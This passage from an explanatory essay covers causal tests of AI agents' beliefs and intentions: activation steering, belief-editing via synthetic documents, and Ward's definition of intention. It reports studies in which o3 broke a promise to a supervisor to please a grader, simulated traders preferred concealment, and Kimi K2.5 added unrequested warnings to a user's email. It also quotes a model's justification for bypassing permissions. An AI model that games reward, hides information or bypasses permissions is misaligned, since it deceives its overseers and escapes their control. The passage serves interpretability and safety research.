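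The experiments that steered a Sokoban agent onto a chosen route were tests of this kind, and a similar test has been done with language. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represents a rhyme word before it writes the line that will end in it. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread injected the representation of "rabbit" or "green" while the model was completing 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the new line ended in the injected word. The model also changed the rest of the line to lead up to that word. After a first line about moonlight, a second line about "the peaceful night" became one about the path of a white rabbit. Merely disturbing the model's processing would be unlikely to produce a sentence that leads up to the injected word.

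Changing what a model believes about the world is harder. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying the representation of the belief a model had not acted on moved its decision consistently towards that belief. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less success with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, which had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door on a small grid. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to the model's activations produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing all the activations over the last twelve tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

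Changing the model's written reasoning worked far better. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from a decision that ended in a different move, the model gave that move 60 to 67 per cent of the probability and its original move 13 to 17 per cent. But reasoning that already favours a move directly prompts the model to choose it. To test a prediction, the new text would have to describe the grid differently, for instance by placing a wall on the left, and leave the choice of move to the model.

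Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what they believe the grader rewards, the grader being the automated process that scores answers during training. To change a model's beliefs, they trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after training on the first set of documents and 9 per cent after training on the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

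The design needs the opposed preferences because, when Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about only one party's preference in preliminary experiments, the models inferred that other parties shared it. A model that wrote code in the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to please users. Similarly, in the robot example, activations copied from a scene with a blocked right corridor may also carry a prediction about the left one, so the engineer should check what else has changed. The o3 result also describes a disposition, since further training alters the whole network, whereas overwriting a prediction in a recorded episode tests the decision itself.

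Changing the content of a reason can also reveal a case like the climber's, in which a reason causes an act without being the reason for it. Shkolnikov gave the simulated trader the objective of maximising quarterly returns. If the models had been acting on that objective, it should have made them conceal less when concealment cost money. Under positive phrasing, it raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The objective therefore increased the preference for concealment even when concealment worked against it. Perhaps the instruction made the trader seem like someone who hides things. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard.

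Reading the prediction more carefully cannot replace these experiments. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The tools usually produced descriptions of both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never of a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a statement such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate.

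### Acting on a prediction without aiming at anything

A robot could pass every row of the content test by reflex. Training might have linked "left blocked" to a right turn and "right blocked" to a left turn, without the robot representing what would happen if it did otherwise. The prediction's content would then explain the turn, but that would not be enough to show that the robot turned in order to avoid a collision.

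The guarantee test can separate the two. Suppose the engineer gives the robot a prediction that a curtain blocks the left corridor but that the robot can drive through it without delay. A robot that turns right in order to arrive should now go left, because it will arrive either way, while a robot with the reflex still turns right.

Some legal definitions of intention require less. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition to agents that learn by reward and don't plan. On Duff's account, someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This doesn't require planning, so even the reflex might count as intentional if training had rewarded the robot for arriving, though the paper acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.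 Duff also suggests asking whether the agent would consider the act a failure if a particular effect didn't occur. An engineer could test this by watching what the robot does next. If the right corridor is also blocked, a robot that was trying to arrive should look for another route.

### Several reasons at once

Guaranteeing one outcome may change nothing if the agent had other reasons to act. Ward and colleagues' example is Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5. No single benefit would be enough to make her give, but all three together leave her with a gain of 7:

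| Guaranteed if she keeps her money | Value of keeping it | Does she still give? |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 0 | yes |
| One benefit | 4 | yes |
| Two benefits | 8 | no |

None of the benefits seems to be a reason when tested alone, so the full definition uses sets of outcomes. Any two of the benefits form a smallest sufficient set, and each benefit belongs to such a set, so Alice intended all three. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, belongs to no such set. The drawback of this solution is the number of sets to test. Ten candidate outcomes make 1,023 sets, and Ward and colleagues did not check every possible set even for CoinRun.

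In current models, some reasons hide the effect of others. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar whose main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced this to 35 per cent, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent only when the researchers removed several factors together. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65 to 59 per cent by itself, but from 19 to 3 per cent once most of the other reasons were gone.

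The order of importance was different in the model's own justifications. When it gave a warning, it cited protecting investors every time and ethical concerns 84 per cent of the time, although removing the ethical content had the larger effect. The model warned the company's board in 88 per cent of runs and the company's landlords in 11 per cent, which suggests that it was partly responding to what the recipient stood to lose. Aditya and Gerson acknowledge that it is often hard to know everything that such an edit changes.

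### Agents that fall short of their own beliefs

All these tests compare what an agent does with what a sensible agent would do, but real agents often don't act sensibly. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to move into it. If a robot is that unreliable, its failure to respond to a new prediction may be an ordinary mistake rather than evidence that the prediction was never its reason.

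Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition fits an agent better the closer the agent is to optimal. There is some evidence that this problem shrinks as models improve. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief, inferred from a model's answers, could predict its responses to new prompts. The predictions were useful for highly capable models and generally improved with capability. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes replacing the yes-or-no verdict with an intention quotient between 0 and 1, which measures how close an agent's policy comes to achieving a given goal. The quotient allows for mistakes, but a well-trained reflex would also score highly, so it can't show that a prediction was the reason for a single turn.

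The need for a shared model of the world is harder to avoid. An act fits many combinations of belief and goal, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that with language models, unlike animals, researchers can't take even the basic drives for granted. A robot that predicts "left corridor blocked" should turn right if it is making a delivery, but left if its job is to clear obstructions. An engineer who doesn't know the goal can't say in advance which action the new prediction should produce. Someone investigating a delivery robot at least has its task specification, and can test the suspected goal separately by moving the destination and checking whether the route changes to match.
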